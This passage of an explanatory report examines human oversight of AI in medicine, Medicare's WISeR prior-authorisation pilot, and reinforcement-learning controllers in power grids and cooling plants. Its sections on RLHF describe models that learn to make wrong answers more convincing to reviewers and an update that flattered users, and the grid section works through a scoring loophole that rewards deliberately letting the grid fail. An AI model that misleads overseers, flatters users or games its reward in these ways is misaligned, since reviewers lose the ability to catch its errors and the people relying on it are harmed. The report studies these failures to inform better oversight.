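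This result matters more than most of the others for reward-driven errors, because a systematic bias affects the same sort of patient each time. Axios gives the example of a model that learns to underdiagnose heart disease in women because the doctors in its training data did. An explanation of one prediction might list a woman's symptoms and X-ray findings accurately without revealing that the training labels were wrong.

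Another common proposal is to display how confident the AI is. *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis, decision switching* (Rainey, Bond and colleagues, 2025) tested both remedies with 40 radiographers and 54 students. Participants looked at X-rays of arms and hands and decided whether anything was wrong. They then saw a heatmap of the areas that had influenced the AI, followed by its diagnosis and its confidence as a percentage. The model had done well in laboratory tests but was right on only 12 of the 21 examinations in the study.

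The feedback generally improved accuracy, but not when the AI was wrong, which is when an overseer most needs it. It also did not help students with X-rays that showed an abnormality. Participants judged each image before seeing any feedback, so this was also a test of combined remedies rather than displays alone.

A confidence figure of 95% is an estimate of the chance that a system's output matches the label it was trained to predict. If that label is the wrong target, such as next year's spending, the figure could be perfectly calibrated and still give a doctor no information about whether a patient needs care. Uncertainty displays are more useful for unfamiliar or blurry images, where the model's output is less reliable.

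Training doctors has not removed the problem either. AI-Rx, a healthcare newsletter, describes a randomised trial of 44 physicians who had completed 20 hours of training on how language models work and how to spot their errors. Each physician worked through six cases and could consult suggestions from ChatGPT. For half of the physicians, the researchers had inserted errors into the suggestions for three of the cases.

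Qazi and colleagues (2025), who ran the trial, report average diagnostic scores of 84.9% with error-free suggestions and 73.3% with the altered set. If the whole gap came from the three altered cases, faulty advice lowered scores on each of them by about 23 percentage points. AI-Rx concludes that better education isn't the solution. That goes too far, because every physician in the trial had the training, so there was no untrained group to compare them with. The training may have helped a good deal even though faulty advice still had a large effect.

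Language models may also make automation bias worse because their answers are worded confidently. Sánchez considers this plausible but found no study that tested it directly.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) suggests helping users form accurate expectations of a system's performance, and notes that the strength of automation bias seems to vary with the task, the interface and who is accountable. In the heart-sound study, participants had received a precise accuracy figure that became more misleading with every block, so accurate expectations would have helped only if somebody had kept them up to date.

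### Training on human approval

The experiments so far measure how many of an AI's errors people catch, taking those errors as fixed. But people's judgements also influence which errors many language models make, because developers often train them using reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People rate or compare a model's answers, and the developer trains a second model to predict their ratings. The developer then uses reinforcement learning to adjust the language model to produce answers with high predicted ratings.

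Approval is a proxy for being right. Let q be the share of answers that are right, a the share of right answers that reviewers approve, and b the share of wrong answers that they approve. The share of all answers that reviewers approve is

qa + (1 − q)b.

Training can raise this figure by increasing q, which is the desired effect, or by increasing b. The numbers in this table are invented.

| | Answers that are right | Right answers approved | Wrong answers approved | All answers approved |
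|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 70% | 90% | 40% | 75% |
| Model makes fewer mistakes | 80% | 90% | 40% | 80% |
| Model's mistakes become more convincing | 70% | 90% | 57% | 80% |

The last two models earn the same reward. The last one is no more accurate than before training, but reviewers now catch 43% of its mistakes, down from 60%. This can happen without the developer or the model intending it, because training reinforces polished mistakes as well as right answers when reviewers cannot tell them apart.

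Wen, Zhong and colleagues demonstrated the effect in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024). They gave people between 3 and 10 minutes to judge a model's answers to questions about a long text, or its solutions to programming problems. After RLHF, people judged the model's answers correct more often, but the answers were no more accurate. The share of wrong answers that people approved rose by about 24 percentage points on the reading questions and 18 on the programming problems. The models are now old and the reviewers were short of time, though many doctors are also short of time.

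In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to its GPT-4o model because it flattered users and agreed with them too readily. The company said that a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings had weakened another reward that had kept flattery in check. Some of its expert testers had felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI released the update because its tests and a trial with users looked good.

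Expert reviewers can be misled by plausible answers. *Artificial Intelligence and the Ethical Foundations of Cardiothoracic Surgery* describes a study by Leon and colleagues in which surgeons rated answers from five language models on 15 complex heart surgery scenarios. The surgeons then saw expert reference answers and could revise their ratings. They changed 7.57% of the ratings from favourable to unfavourable and 2.59% the other way. On the most heavily weighted criteria, they changed 10.16% of the ratings to unfavourable.

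Most of the surgeons' ratings stood, but about three-quarters of the corrections went in the same direction. A developer who trained a model on the original ratings would have rewarded those mistakes. Leon and colleagues did not do this, so they measured the flaw in the reward but not the damage from training on it.

The discharge summaries suggest what that damage might look like in a hospital. If a developer trained the model on doctors' edits, with a penalty for each passage they changed, the model would be penalized for about four in five of its unsupported additions but only about one in four of its wrong abbreviations. Training would therefore discourage unsupported additions much more strongly than wrong abbreviations. After a few rounds, doctors would have fewer corrections to make, but a larger share of the remaining errors would be ones they tend to miss.

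Human oversight is weakest here because the doctors overseeing the assistant on the ward are likely to miss the same mistakes as the reviewers who rated its answers during training. A better reward would be based on evidence such as a reference answer, a later biopsy or a call to the patient a week after discharge, rather than the reviewers' first impression. This evidence costs more and takes longer to get, which is presumably why developers ask for ratings instead.

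### Overriding good advice

Doctors who oversee AI can also do harm by rejecting correct advice, and this becomes a bigger concern as the systems improve. So the findings above don't necessarily mean that doctors should be more suspicious of AI.

Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026) describes a study, published in *Science* in October 2026, in which an AI system and generalist physicians worked through simulated cases by asking questions and ordering tests. On very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, the AI was right 83% of the time and physicians with reference materials were right 36% of the time. On more typical emergency cases, the figures were 80% and 47%. A physician who always preferred their own diagnosis in those emergency cases would have rejected a correct answer from the AI about a third of the time.

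Doctors seem to leave some of this benefit unused. In *A randomized crossover study of cardiologist reporting of severe aortic stenosis*, Playford, Brescacin and colleagues (2026) gave five cardiologists 200 heart ultrasounds, half of them from patients with a severely narrowed aortic valve. The AI classified all 100 severe cases correctly, but the cardiologists' diagnosis rates did not improve with its help. However, they agreed with one another more, worked faster and made better referrals for further tests. Some of the researchers work for Echo IQ, a company that sells heart ultrasound software, so an independent replication would be useful.

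Physicians in another study were much more willing to change their minds. Goh, Bunning and colleagues (2025), in *Physician clinical decision modification and bias assessment in a randomized controlled trial*, showed 50 physicians a video of a patient with chest pain, played by either a white man or a Black woman, and asked them four questions about what to do. The right answer to the first question was to give a full dose of aspirin and send the patient to the emergency department, but only 12% chose it at first. After the physicians received advice from GPT-4, average scores rose from 47% to 65% among those who saw the white man and from 63% to 80% among those who saw the Black woman.

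Goh and colleagues also cite two earlier trials in which doctors with a language model did no better than the model alone. In one of them, on diagnosis, the model alone outperformed doctors who could use it.

Whether an overseer improves on an AI depends on how accurate it already is. Suppose that all mistakes do equal harm and that an overseer who rejects a wrong answer replaces it with a right one. By the same arithmetic as before, an overseer with detection rate d and false-alarm rate f then improves on an AI of accuracy r only if

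r < d / (d + f).

For the surgeons, with d at 39.4% and f at 23.1%, the limit is about 63%. Their review would improve the results of a system that was right half the time but worsen those of one that was right 80% of the time. In the first block of the heart-sound study, participants must have rejected between about 10% and 21% of the AI's nine correct answers, depending on whether they caught its single mistake. If we assume they would have caught 58% of its errors, as they did in the last block, the limit is between 74% and 86%. The AI was 90% accurate in the first block, which is above that range, and participants using it were less accurate than it was alone.

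To reject more wrong diagnoses than right ones, an overseer of a system as accurate as Microsoft's was on the emergency cases would have to be more than four times as likely to reject a diagnosis when it is wrong as when it is right. This doesn't prove that such a system should work alone, because stopping one fatal error can be worth several needless second opinions.

The formula also assumes that "right" means right for the patient. If an AI matches its training label 95% of the time but the label is poor, its advertised accuracy will make every objection look like a false alarm. A hospital might then discourage overrides, even when a nurse or doctor has noticed something the label left out.

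Malpractice law could also discourage doctors from overruling an AI. *Doctors who disagree with AI could face legal jeopardy* (Bettelheim, 2026) reports research suggesting that doctors who go against an AI may be more likely to lose a malpractice suit. That risk would give doctors a personal reason to accept doubtful advice, which would weaken what Sterz and colleagues call fitting intentions.

An AI assistant's advice can also get worse over time. When Goh and colleagues gave ChatGPT the same chest pain case in May 2024, a year after generating the advice for their study, it sometimes recommended a stress test within two or three days instead of sending the patient to the emergency department. Before seeing any advice, 62% of the physicians in the study had made the same mistake.

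## AI contractors reviewing Medicare requests

In WISeR, a US government pilot, companies use AI to review treatment requests and can earn money from wrong denials. The clinicians who are supposed to stop those denials work for the companies. By contrast, the doctors in the experiments above gained nothing when they missed an AI's mistake.

Medicare insures Americans who are 65 or older or have disabilities. In traditional Medicare, doctors usually treat patients first and bill afterwards, and only a short list of procedures needed approval in advance (Hanson, *AI Companies Stand to Gain From Medicare Savings as Patients Fear Care Cuts*). The Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction (WISeR) Model lengthened that list on 1 January 2026 in Arizona, New Jersey, Ohio, Oklahoma, Texas and Washington. The pilot covers 13 services, including steroid injections into the spine (Tahir, 2026, *Medicare’s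 AI Push Snarls Patients and Doctors in Errors and Delays*). The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), which runs Medicare, plans to continue it until the end of 2031.

CMS's *Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction (WISeR) Model Request for Applications (RFA)* (2025) gives the agency's reasons for trying this. Traditional Medicare pays for each service, so doctors earn more by providing more. By one estimate, it spent between $1.9 billion and $5.8 billion on low-value services in 2022. Half-yearly spending on five outpatient procedures, including eyelid surgery, fell from $51 million to $35 million after CMS began to require approval for them. When CMS did the same for routine ambulance trips, an evaluation found no rise in emergency visits, hospital stays or deaths.

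Those results support prior authorisation (approval before treatment), but not WISeR's way of paying reviewers. CMS pays its regular regional contractors for the cost of their reviews, whatever they decide. WISeR companies receive a share of the spending that their denials prevent.

### From request to decision

CMS assigned a different company to each participating state, and TechTarget's *Meet the 6 vendors participating in the CMS WISeR Model* lists them as Cohere Health, Genzeon, Humata Health, Innovaccer, Virtix Health and Zyter. Before giving one of the listed treatments, a doctor can send the company a request with the patient's records. The doctor can also treat the patient without sending a request, but the company then reviews the claim before Medicare pays.

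Under WISeR, the company's software may approve a request on its own, but CMS requires a human clinician with relevant expertise to review every denial. To oversee the software, the clinician has to find the requests it has wrongly flagged for denial.

After a denial, the doctor can resubmit the request any number of times and ask to discuss it with one of the company's clinicians. A formal appeal is riskier because, according to CMS's *WISeR Participant Guide* (2026), appeal rights begin only after the doctor has provided the treatment and Medicare has refused the claim. If the company found the treatment medically unnecessary, the doctor must also warn the patient beforehand that Medicare will probably not pay. A patient who can't risk the bill may therefore never get to appeal, even with a good case for treatment.

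### What a denial earns

For each denial of a request that stands, CMS pays the company

P = B × (1 − D) × 25% × Q.

B is a benchmark, the average amount Medicare recently paid in that state when a patient had the treatment. D is the share of claims for the treatment that Medicare denied as medically unnecessary in 2025. The formula includes D so that the company does not earn money from savings Medicare was already making. Q is a quality multiplier of 100%, 95% or 90%.

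In an invented example, the benchmark is $1,000, D is 4% and the quality multiplier is 100%, so a denial that stands earns $240. In this example, running the software costs the company $10 per request, a clinician's review costs $30, and handling a resubmission costs another $40.

| Company's decision | Payment | Cost | Net result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval by software | $0 | $10 | −$10 |
| Right denial that stands | $240 | $40 | +$200 |
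| Wrong denial that nobody challenges | $240 | $40 | +$200 |
| Wrong denial that the company reverses on resubmission | $0 | $80 | −$80 |

The company loses $10 on every approval, and it earns as much from a wrong denial that nobody challenges as from a correct one. If x is the share of wrong denials that doctors succeed in reversing, the company earns an average of 200 − 280x dollars per wrong denial. It therefore does better by wrongly denying a request than by approving it whenever x is below 75%.

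Data from Medicare Advantage, the private alternative to traditional Medicare, suggest that most people do not challenge a denial. The health research group KFF found that patients and doctors appealed 11.7% of the requests these plans denied in 2023. More than 75% of appeals succeed, according to OPB's *Washington seniors face denied, delayed care under AI Medicare review program* (2026). People who appeal probably have stronger cases than those who don't, so the share of all denials that are wrong is probably lower. Challenges should be more common under WISeR, because resubmitting a request is easier than appealing. But unless doctors contest most wrong denials, the threat of losing the payment is a weak deterrent.

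The quality multiplier is weak too. Low scores reduce payments by only 5% to 10%, according to *New Records Reveal Problems with Medicare’s AI Prior Authorization Experiment* (Cohen, 2026), written for the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group that sued CMS for records about the pilot. In the invented example, a company would earn $240,000 from 1,000 correct denials, and the worst score would cost it $24,000. About 130 unchallenged wrong denials would make up the loss. Further wrong denials would carry no extra quality penalty, because the multiplier cannot fall below 90%.

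An exemption meant to help careful doctors creates another conflict of interest. Doctors no longer have to seek approval if they submit at least ten requests in an assessment period and 90% are approved. The company's decisions determine who qualifies, but it earns nothing from denying requests once a doctor is exempt. By wrongly denying two of a doctor's ten requests, it could keep all of that doctor's later requests under review.

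CMS has stronger penalties than these. It audits decisions against Medicare's coverage rules and can withhold payment, demand a corrective action plan or end a company's participation. CMS's *WISeR Model Payment Methodology* adds that a company receives only one payment per patient for a given treatment and bears the cost of every resubmission, which gives it a reason to decide correctly the first time. A company that hopes to stay until 2031 may value its place far more than $240. The strength of this deterrent depends on how many wrong denials the audits find.

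### A proxy in the contract

WISeR aims to refuse payment for unnecessary treatment and pay for the rest, but the contract uses a proxy for that goal, the value of denials that stand. The developers of the care programme algorithm put a poor proxy, cost, into the training label. Because WISeR's proxy is in the contract, it would remain even if every company used a perfectly accurate model.

No public evidence shows that any of the six companies trained a model to deny requests. EFF says little is known about how the algorithms work or what data the companies used to train them.

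A company could respond to the contract without changing its model. For example, it could raise the threshold for automatic approval, which would send more borderline requests to reviewers, or give each reviewer more cases per hour. At least one company, Innovaccer, began instead by automatically approving every request. About a month before the launch, it told CMS that it would do this until its software was ready, although it could earn nothing from those approvals.

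Unlike most of the overseers described so far, WISeR reviewers can often recognise a wrong denial from a single file, because they can compare the patient's records with a published coverage rule. Their weak point is more likely to be what Sterz and colleagues call fitting intentions. In the example, the company loses $240 when a reviewer changes an unchallenged denial into an approval.

Prior authorisation laws generally restrict pay that depends on coverage decisions, and the *CMS Payment Model Navigator* describes WISeR as a departure from those laws. CMS does require the companies to disclose financial interests and to have a conflict-of-interest policy for their governing bodies. These requirements may reveal a director's shares in a rival, but reviewers still depend on the company for work even if they own no shares.

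### The first three months

CMS has not published denial rates for all six companies. The records EFF obtained show that two of them denied more than 20,000 requests between January and March 2026, and that Virtix, the company for Washington state, denied more requests than it approved.

By comparison, Medicare Advantage plans denied 6.4% of requests in 2023, according to KFF. That figure covers all kinds of treatment. CMS chose the WISeR treatments because it considered them prone to waste or fraud, so a higher rate is unsurprising. Companies may also deny a request because of missing documents or technical errors, which were probably common while doctors were learning the system. Virtix's rate therefore combines denials of unnecessary treatment, denials for incomplete paperwork and mistaken denials in unknown proportions.

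In a survey by their association, Washington's hospitals reported that denials were often inconsistent with clinical criteria and lacked clear reasons, according to Healthcare Dive. Hospitals are not neutral, because they lose income when Medicare refuses a treatment, but they do have the patients' records.

The evidence of delays is stronger. CMS expects a decision within three days, but one request in EFF's records took 83. Sen. Cantwell's office reports that patients at the 16 surveyed hospitals waited two to four times longer than before for the procedures. One provider had nearly 100 patients waiting for spinal injections, according to Fierce Healthcare's *AI-powered prior authorizations for Medicare have greatly delayed care*. Tahir describes an Oklahoma cattle farmer who spent ten hours on the road to get one injection because he learned on his first trip that he needed approval.

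A rushed launch seems to explain these delays better than misaligned optimisation, because a company earns nothing by leaving a request unanswered and slow decisions lower its quality score. CMS started the pilot six months after announcing it, despite warnings from doctors and from Innovaccer.

### Warnings from Medicare

In October 2026, Cohen and Guariglia released more than 800 further pages in *New Records Obtained by EFF Expose More Problems with Medicare’s AI Experiment*. The pages include letters in which CMS confronted four of the six companies during the first three months. Hanson describes the letters and the replies.

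| Company and state | What CMS wrote | What the company replied |
|---|---|---|
| Genzeon, New Jersey | 459 cases were awaiting a decision letter, some for 23 days | It took "full responsibility" and had fixed most of the causes |
| Zyter, Arizona | It had sent no decision letters to doctors or patients | The problems were technical and did not affect clinical review; it had met deadlines since 28 February |
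| Virtix, Washington | Some decision letters were blank or incomplete, and its pattern of denials raised questions | No written reply in the release |
| Innovaccer, Ohio | Its online portal was still not working after an extension; CMS might withhold payments | No written reply in the release |

Only the letter to Virtix includes concerns about the decisions themselves. Parker Poe's *CMS Enforcement Action Heightens Scrutiny of AI-Assisted Medicare Reviews* (2026) reports that CMS later required a corrective action plan from Virtix for missing the 72-hour limit, rather than for those decisions. CMS can measure lateness from timestamps, but finding a wrong denial requires another clinician to read the file. Hanson notes that the letters do not establish that any patient lost necessary care.

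The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, concluded in *Applicability of the Congressional Review Act to Notice* (2026) that the notice launching the WISeR pilot was a rule, so CMS should have submitted it to Congress before it took effect. CMS's parent department had argued that the notice was only guidance. GAO also found that the notice "effectively transfers decision-making authority" over some claims to the companies. GAO was giving a legal opinion and did not check whether the companies' denials were correct.

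Opponents in Congress have not stopped the pilot. In July 2026 the Senate voted 46–50 against taking up a resolution to repeal it. A month earlier, a House committee had approved a bill that included a ban on funding for WISeR, but the bill stalled. Congress instead passed a temporary spending law, which expires on 11 December 2026 and left the pilot running.

In April, CMS postponed reviews of two services, deep brain stimulation and a spinal decompression procedure, according to Georgetown CHIR's *CMS’s WISeR Model Faces Potential Repeal Following GAO Determination*. A planning document from June 2025 lists cancer treatment, MRI scans and air ambulances as possible additions to the pilot. Wrong denials and delays would do more harm in these services than in the elective treatments CMS started with.

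### How often reviewers overrule the software

The published figures don't show how often WISeR clinicians approve requests that the software marked for denial. For example, a company that denied 55 of 100 requests would report the same number of denials whether its software marked 55 for denial and clinicians overruled none, or it marked 80 and clinicians overruled 25.

CMS's request for applications lists data that the companies may have to report, including approvals, denials, processing times, resubmissions and reversals of their own denials. The list does not include disagreements between clinicians and software. *Democrats push for more data on Medicare AI prior authorization pilot* (Olsen, 2026) describes lawmakers' request that CMS release more information about the pilot.

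The share of cases in which clinicians overruled the software would not show what share of its wrong denials they caught, because a clinician might overrule a correct denial and let a wrong one stand. To measure that detection rate, someone outside the company would have to review a sample of the requests that the software had marked for denial, including those that clinicians approved, without knowing what the clinicians had decided.

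The number of denials does not prove that the reviews were hasty. If a clinician spent 15 minutes on each of 20,000 denials, the work would take 5,000 hours, or about three months for ten people working full time, and two companies could easily employ that many. But the participant guide sets no minimum review time, and its three-day limit and the quality score reward speed.

### Earlier disputes over automated denials

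A doctor may sign a denial after almost no review. In 2023, the news organisation ProPublica reported that doctors at the insurer Cigna had denied more than 300,000 claims in two months, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. A system called PxDx had flagged claims where the test did not match an approved diagnosis, and doctors could reject them in batches.

Cigna replied that PxDx used simple sorting rather than AI, and that it did not prevent anyone from getting care because it checked bills for tests patients had already had. Patients sued Cigna in California in July 2023. In March 2025 a federal judge dismissed part of the case and let the rest proceed.

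UnitedHealth Group's subsidiary naviHealth used an algorithm, nH Predict, to estimate how long patients would need care in a nursing home or rehabilitation centre after leaving hospital. A lawsuit filed in Minnesota in November 2023 alleges that UnitedHealth used these estimates to override doctors and end payment early, even though about nine in ten of the denials that patients appealed were reversed. Few patients appealed, so that figure would not show what share of all denials were wrong. UnitedHealth says that the tool does not make coverage decisions. In February 2025 a federal judge dismissed most of the claims but allowed those for breach of contract and breach of the duty of good faith to continue.

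According to a 2023 investigation by the news outlet STAT, managers at naviHealth told staff to keep patients' stays within 1% of the algorithm's estimate. If so, staff had a personal reason to agree with the algorithm even when a patient clearly needed a longer stay. The target would also have made the algorithm look accurate, because staff would have ended patients' stays on roughly the day it predicted.

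### State laws on who may deny

Crowell & Moring's *WISeR Under Scrutiny* connects the EFF lawsuit to wider interest in the role of human reviewers, including state efforts to regulate how insurers use AI. Laws in California, Texas and Arizona each take a different approach.

California's Senate Bill 1120, in force since January 2025, allows only a physician or another qualified health professional to deny care as medically unnecessary. It also requires AI tools to use the patient's own medical history and circumstances, not only data about groups. Texas's Senate Bill 815, in force since September 2025, prohibits automated systems from making such denials, even in part. Arizona's House Bill 2175, in force since July 2026, requires a medical director to review each denial personally, exercise independent medical judgement and not rely solely on another source's recommendation.

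None of the three laws sets a minimum review time or requires the reviewer to be independent of the insurer. Arizona's comes closest because it requires independent judgement, which a doctor who approves a batch of denials without opening the files has plainly not exercised. But a doctor who reads each file can satisfy the law while working for an insurer that wants fewer approvals.

A minimum review time would be a crude rule because a reviewer can spot a missing form in seconds but may need an hour to assess a disputed spinal operation. A company could also comply by making reviewers wait before they click. Restricting pay that depends on denials would address the conflict of interest more directly.

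These state laws apply to state-regulated insurers, not to traditional Medicare, although Texas and Arizona are both in the pilot. A Texan with private insurance may therefore have a legal protection against automated denials that a neighbour on traditional Medicare lacks. The neighbour must rely on CMS to enforce its requirement that a clinician review every denial.

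## Learning controllers in power grids and cooling plants

Another clinician can review the file of a wrongly denied Medicare request weeks later, but a bad decision in a power grid can cause a blackout within minutes, so an operator has to catch it almost at once. Engineers have tried two ways of supervising controllers trained by reinforcement learning. The controller either advises an operator, who makes the decision, or acts by itself within limits that people have set. Grid researchers mostly aim for the first approach, while commercial buildings and a chemical plant have used the second.

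### A power grid as a game

A power line that carries too much current overheats and sags. If it disconnects, its power flows through other lines, which may then overload. Grid operators can prevent this by paying power stations to change their output (redispatching). They can also reroute power by switching lines on or off, or by changing how lines connect inside a substation. Rerouting costs almost nothing, but a single substation can have more than 65,000 possible configurations, far too many for an operator to compare.

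RTE, which runs France's transmission grid, launched the Learning to Run a Power Network competitions in 2019 to explore whether reinforcement learning could help operate a grid. Entrants submit a program, called an agent, that runs a simulated grid. *Optimizing Power Grid Topologies with Reinforcement Learning* (van der Sar, Zocca and Bhulai, 2025) explains that the agent receives the state of the grid every five minutes, including the load on each line, and chooses an action. The first competition, on a grid of 14 substations, let agents only reroute power. Later ones used up to 118 substations and also let agents adjust the output of power stations, cut back wind and solar output, or use batteries.

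The rules imitate some physical limits. A line that stays overloaded disconnects automatically, and an agent must wait before changing the same line or substation again. The run ends in "game over" if any customer or power station loses its connection to the grid. Some competitions added an opponent that disconnects lines without warning.

Reinforcement learning did not always do best. The 2021 runner-up simulated 208 possible actions whenever the grid was in danger and chose the one that most reduced the load on the busiest line. The second- and third-placed entries in 2022 did not rely on learning.

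Marchesini, Donnot and colleagues (2025), in *RL2Grid*, worked with grid operators to design a standard set of training tasks. Their reward at each step is

R = αR₁ + βR₂ + ηR₃.

R₁ rewards the agent for keeping the grid running. R₂ rewards spare capacity on the lines and penalises overloads, and R₃ penalises redispatching costs and lost energy. The weights α, β and η set how much each part counts.

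This reward omits wear on the switches, although Marchesini and colleagues note that engineers disagree about how often operators can use them without damaging equipment. Suppose all three weights are 1 and an agent can relieve a line in two ways, both of which keep the grid running. Redispatching scores 0.5 for spare capacity and −0.3 for cost, or 0.2 in total. Rerouting scores 0.4 for spare capacity and 0 for cost, so the agent reroutes. If using the switch did damage worth 0.3, rerouting would be worth only 0.1, and redispatching would be better.

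The waiting periods limit this damage, but an agent loses no points for using the same switch as often as the rules allow. An operator who reviewed one of these actions would see that it relieved a busy line at no cost. The harm would appear only in maintenance records, perhaps years later.

Adding wear to the reward is the obvious remedy, but complicated rewards can be harder for agents to learn from. In *Learning to Run Power Networks*, Zetto, Schäfer and Huang (2026) trained agents on the 14-substation grid with several rewards. Agents given a simple survival reward kept the grid running for an average of 98.43% of a four-week run. Those given a reward that combined several objectives peaked at 4,484 of 8,064 steps, or about 56%. The survival reward had an advantage because Zetto and colleagues judged every agent by survival. An agent that kept the grid running but ruined its switches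 would have scored as well as one that preserved them.

### Warnings and limited attention

The 2021 competition required agents to warn a human operator when they were likely to fail, so that the operator could step in. In *Learning to run a power network with trust*, Marot, Donnot and colleagues (2021) explain that they expect operators to remain in charge of grids for the foreseeable future, but doubt that people can supervise an automated system constantly.

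The competition modelled the operator's attention as a budget. Each warning used one unit, and the budget recovered by 1.5 units a day up to a maximum of three. A warning counted only if it came between 10 and 60 minutes before a blackout, and the ideal was 35 minutes. A later warning would leave the operator no time to study the problem, and an earlier one would be too vague. Warnings also scored more if they named the correct area out of three.

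An agent scored 100 alarm points if it avoided a blackout, up to 100 if it had a blackout but gave a valid warning, and −200 if it had a blackout without one. These points made up 30% of the total score, and the cost of running the grid determined the other 70%. The two best agents each ran the grid for 24 simulated weeks. The last row of the table shows each agent's daily rate of warnings multiplied by the number of days it kept the grid running.

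| | Winner | Runner-up |
|---|---|---|
| Weeks completed without a blackout | 16 of 24 | 16 of 24 |
| Blackouts with a valid warning | 5 of 8 | 4 of 8 |
| Warnings per day | 0.63 | 0.78 |
| Estimated total warnings | 83 | 106 |

By this estimate, the winner sent about 17 warnings for each blackout it predicted. Some of the other warnings may have preceded dangers that the agent then averted. Even so, an operator who studied every warning would usually find that no blackout followed.

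The winner missed three blackouts because its last warning came only ten minutes before each one, too late to count. In two other blackouts, both agents timed their last warning well but named the wrong area. They had no budget left for another warning, and Marot and colleagues suspect that they would otherwise have sent one later, so their good timing was partly luck.

The scoring contained a loophole. Suppose an agent sent a well-placed warning 35 minutes ago and the grid is still fragile. A blackout now would earn it 100 alarm points. If it keeps the grid running, it earns 100 points if all goes well but −200 if a blackout comes later without a valid warning. With p as the chance of that later blackout, the expected alarm score is

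100(1 − p) − 200p = 100 − 300p.

An agent scored only on alarms would earn more points by letting the grid fail immediately. The 70% weight on running costs discouraged this, and Marot and colleagues saw no sign that the leading agents failed deliberately. But those agents relied mostly on hand-written rules for their warnings, so they had little opportunity to learn to exploit the loophole. Marot and colleagues recommend that future agents learn to issue warnings, which would make the design of the score more important.

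Better agents may also fail in ways that are harder to predict. Marot and colleagues tested a simple warning rule on two agents, one that never acted and one that searched for good actions. The rule gave valid warnings in 14 of 24 simulated months for the passive agent and in 10 for the active one. An improved rule, which also simulated further line failures, raised these figures to 21 and 13. When an agent does nothing, an overload usually leads to a blackout. A capable agent fixes many overloads, so warnings about them waste the operator's attention. Its remaining failures have less obvious causes.

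No human operator took part in the competition, and warnings had no effect on the simulated grid. The results therefore measure whether agents can give timely warnings, but not whether an operator would act on them or prevent the blackout. The warnings also cover only blackouts, so they would not alert an operator to an agent that was slowly wearing out switches.

### When alarms fail silently

Operators who rely on alarms may assume that nothing is wrong when none sound. On 14 August 2003, the alarm software failed in the control room of FirstEnergy, an electricity company in Ohio, and the operators did not notice. Over the next hour and a half, three high-voltage lines sagged into overgrown trees and disconnected. Neighbouring grid operators phoned to report trouble, but FirstEnergy's staff saw no alarms and did not realise how serious the problem was. The failures spread across the north-eastern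 United States and Ontario, and about 50 million people lost power.

The joint US–Canadian task force that investigated the blackout named the operators' poor awareness of the grid's condition as a main cause. The operators received evidence by phone that their alarms had not given them, but it came in pieces and contradicted screens that showed nothing wrong. The students in Skitka's study likewise missed events that their automated aid had failed to announce.

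A regular test signal can show that alarm software is still running, but not that it covers every danger. If a controller has the wrong target, it may cause harm without setting off an alarm, even when every alarm works, because nobody has set one for that harm. Adding alarms for everything would lead to the alarm fatigue seen in hospitals.

### Showing operators several options

AI4REALNET, a research project funded by the EU and Switzerland, is developing AI support for people who run power grids, railways and air traffic. *A Conceptual Framework for AI-based Decision Systems in Critical Infrastructures* (Leyli-abadi, Bessa and colleagues, 2025) describes the project's approach, in which the operator and the AI would learn from each other, software would monitor the AI's behaviour, and a compliance officer would check decisions against agreed standards. The AI could also show operators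 patterns in their own decisions to make them aware of their biases.

Leyli-abadi and colleagues describe GridOptions as the first AI decision-support system in a transmission operator's control room. It evaluates possible actions on several objectives and gives the human operator a range of options, with evidence for and against each, instead of one recommendation to accept or reject.

Showing the figures for each objective separately could help an operator notice a reward-driven error. If the cheapest option requires far more switching than the others, the operator can decide whether the saving is worth the extra switching. A single combined score would hide that choice. But the screen can compare options only on objectives that someone has chosen to measure, which would have to include wear on the switches.

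Leyli-abadi and colleagues expect this approach to reduce both blind acceptance and needless rejection. Their paper proposes a design, so it does not measure how many bad options operators would reject. Training the AI on operators' feedback carries the same risk as training language models on human approval, because operators would tend to approve switching that causes wear they cannot see.

### Google moves from advice to control

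Google also started with an advisory system, developed in 2016, which used AI to recommend cooling settings to data-centre operators. Evans and Gao (2016) reported the saving in *DeepMind AI Reduces Google Data Centre Cooling Bill by 40%*.

Two years later the company let the AI change the settings itself. Gamble and Gao (2018) explain in *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control* that the recommendations had required too much effort and supervision to carry out, and that operators asked whether they could get similar savings without doing it by hand. The new system chose settings every five minutes, so a person who had to approve each choice would have made 288 decisions a day.

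Google replaced approval with several layers of checks. The software discards actions whose predicted effects are too uncertain and checks the rest against safety limits that the operators set. The data centre's control system then checks the chosen action against a second set of limits before carrying it out. If the AI breaks a limit anyway, the system automatically switches to a neutral state. Operators can switch the AI off at any time and return to conventional rules.

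Google also restricted the AI to a narrow range of settings, giving up some savings for safety. Cooling efficiency was 12% better than the historical baseline at launch and about 30% better nine months later. These figures measure energy per unit of cooling, so they are not directly comparable with the earlier 40%.

These checks show whether an action is within the limits, but not whether saving energy is the right goal within them. For a data centre, that goal probably comes close, because the limits keep the servers cool enough to protect them.

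Google's system may not count as reinforcement learning. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) leaves it out because no primary source confirms that it is more than predictive control, which forecasts the results of possible actions and picks the best. The distinction matters little for oversight because either kind of system can optimize for a poor target.

### Two buildings and a faulty sensor

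DeepMind, Google and the building-technology company Trane later ran an experiment using similar methods and published far more detail about it. *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Paduraru and colleagues, 2022) describes tests of a controller at a university and at a complex with shops, flats and a clinic. The controller's reward was the negative of the cooling plant's energy use, so it earned a higher reward when the plant used less energy.

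Every five minutes the controller generated up to 100,000 possible combinations of settings, all of which satisfied 59 limits on the settings themselves. Ten neural networks then predicted how much energy each combination would use and how it would affect 24 sensor readings, such as water temperatures. For a reading with an upper limit u, the controller kept a combination only if

μ + σ ≤ u,

where μ is the networks' average prediction and σ measures how much they disagree. If the limit was 45°F, for example, an average prediction of 44.5°F would pass with a disagreement of 0.3°F but fail with one of 0.8°F. From the remaining combinations, the controller usually picked the one with the lowest predicted energy use, after adding a similar margin for disagreement. About 5% of the time it tried a promising but less certain one in order to learn more.

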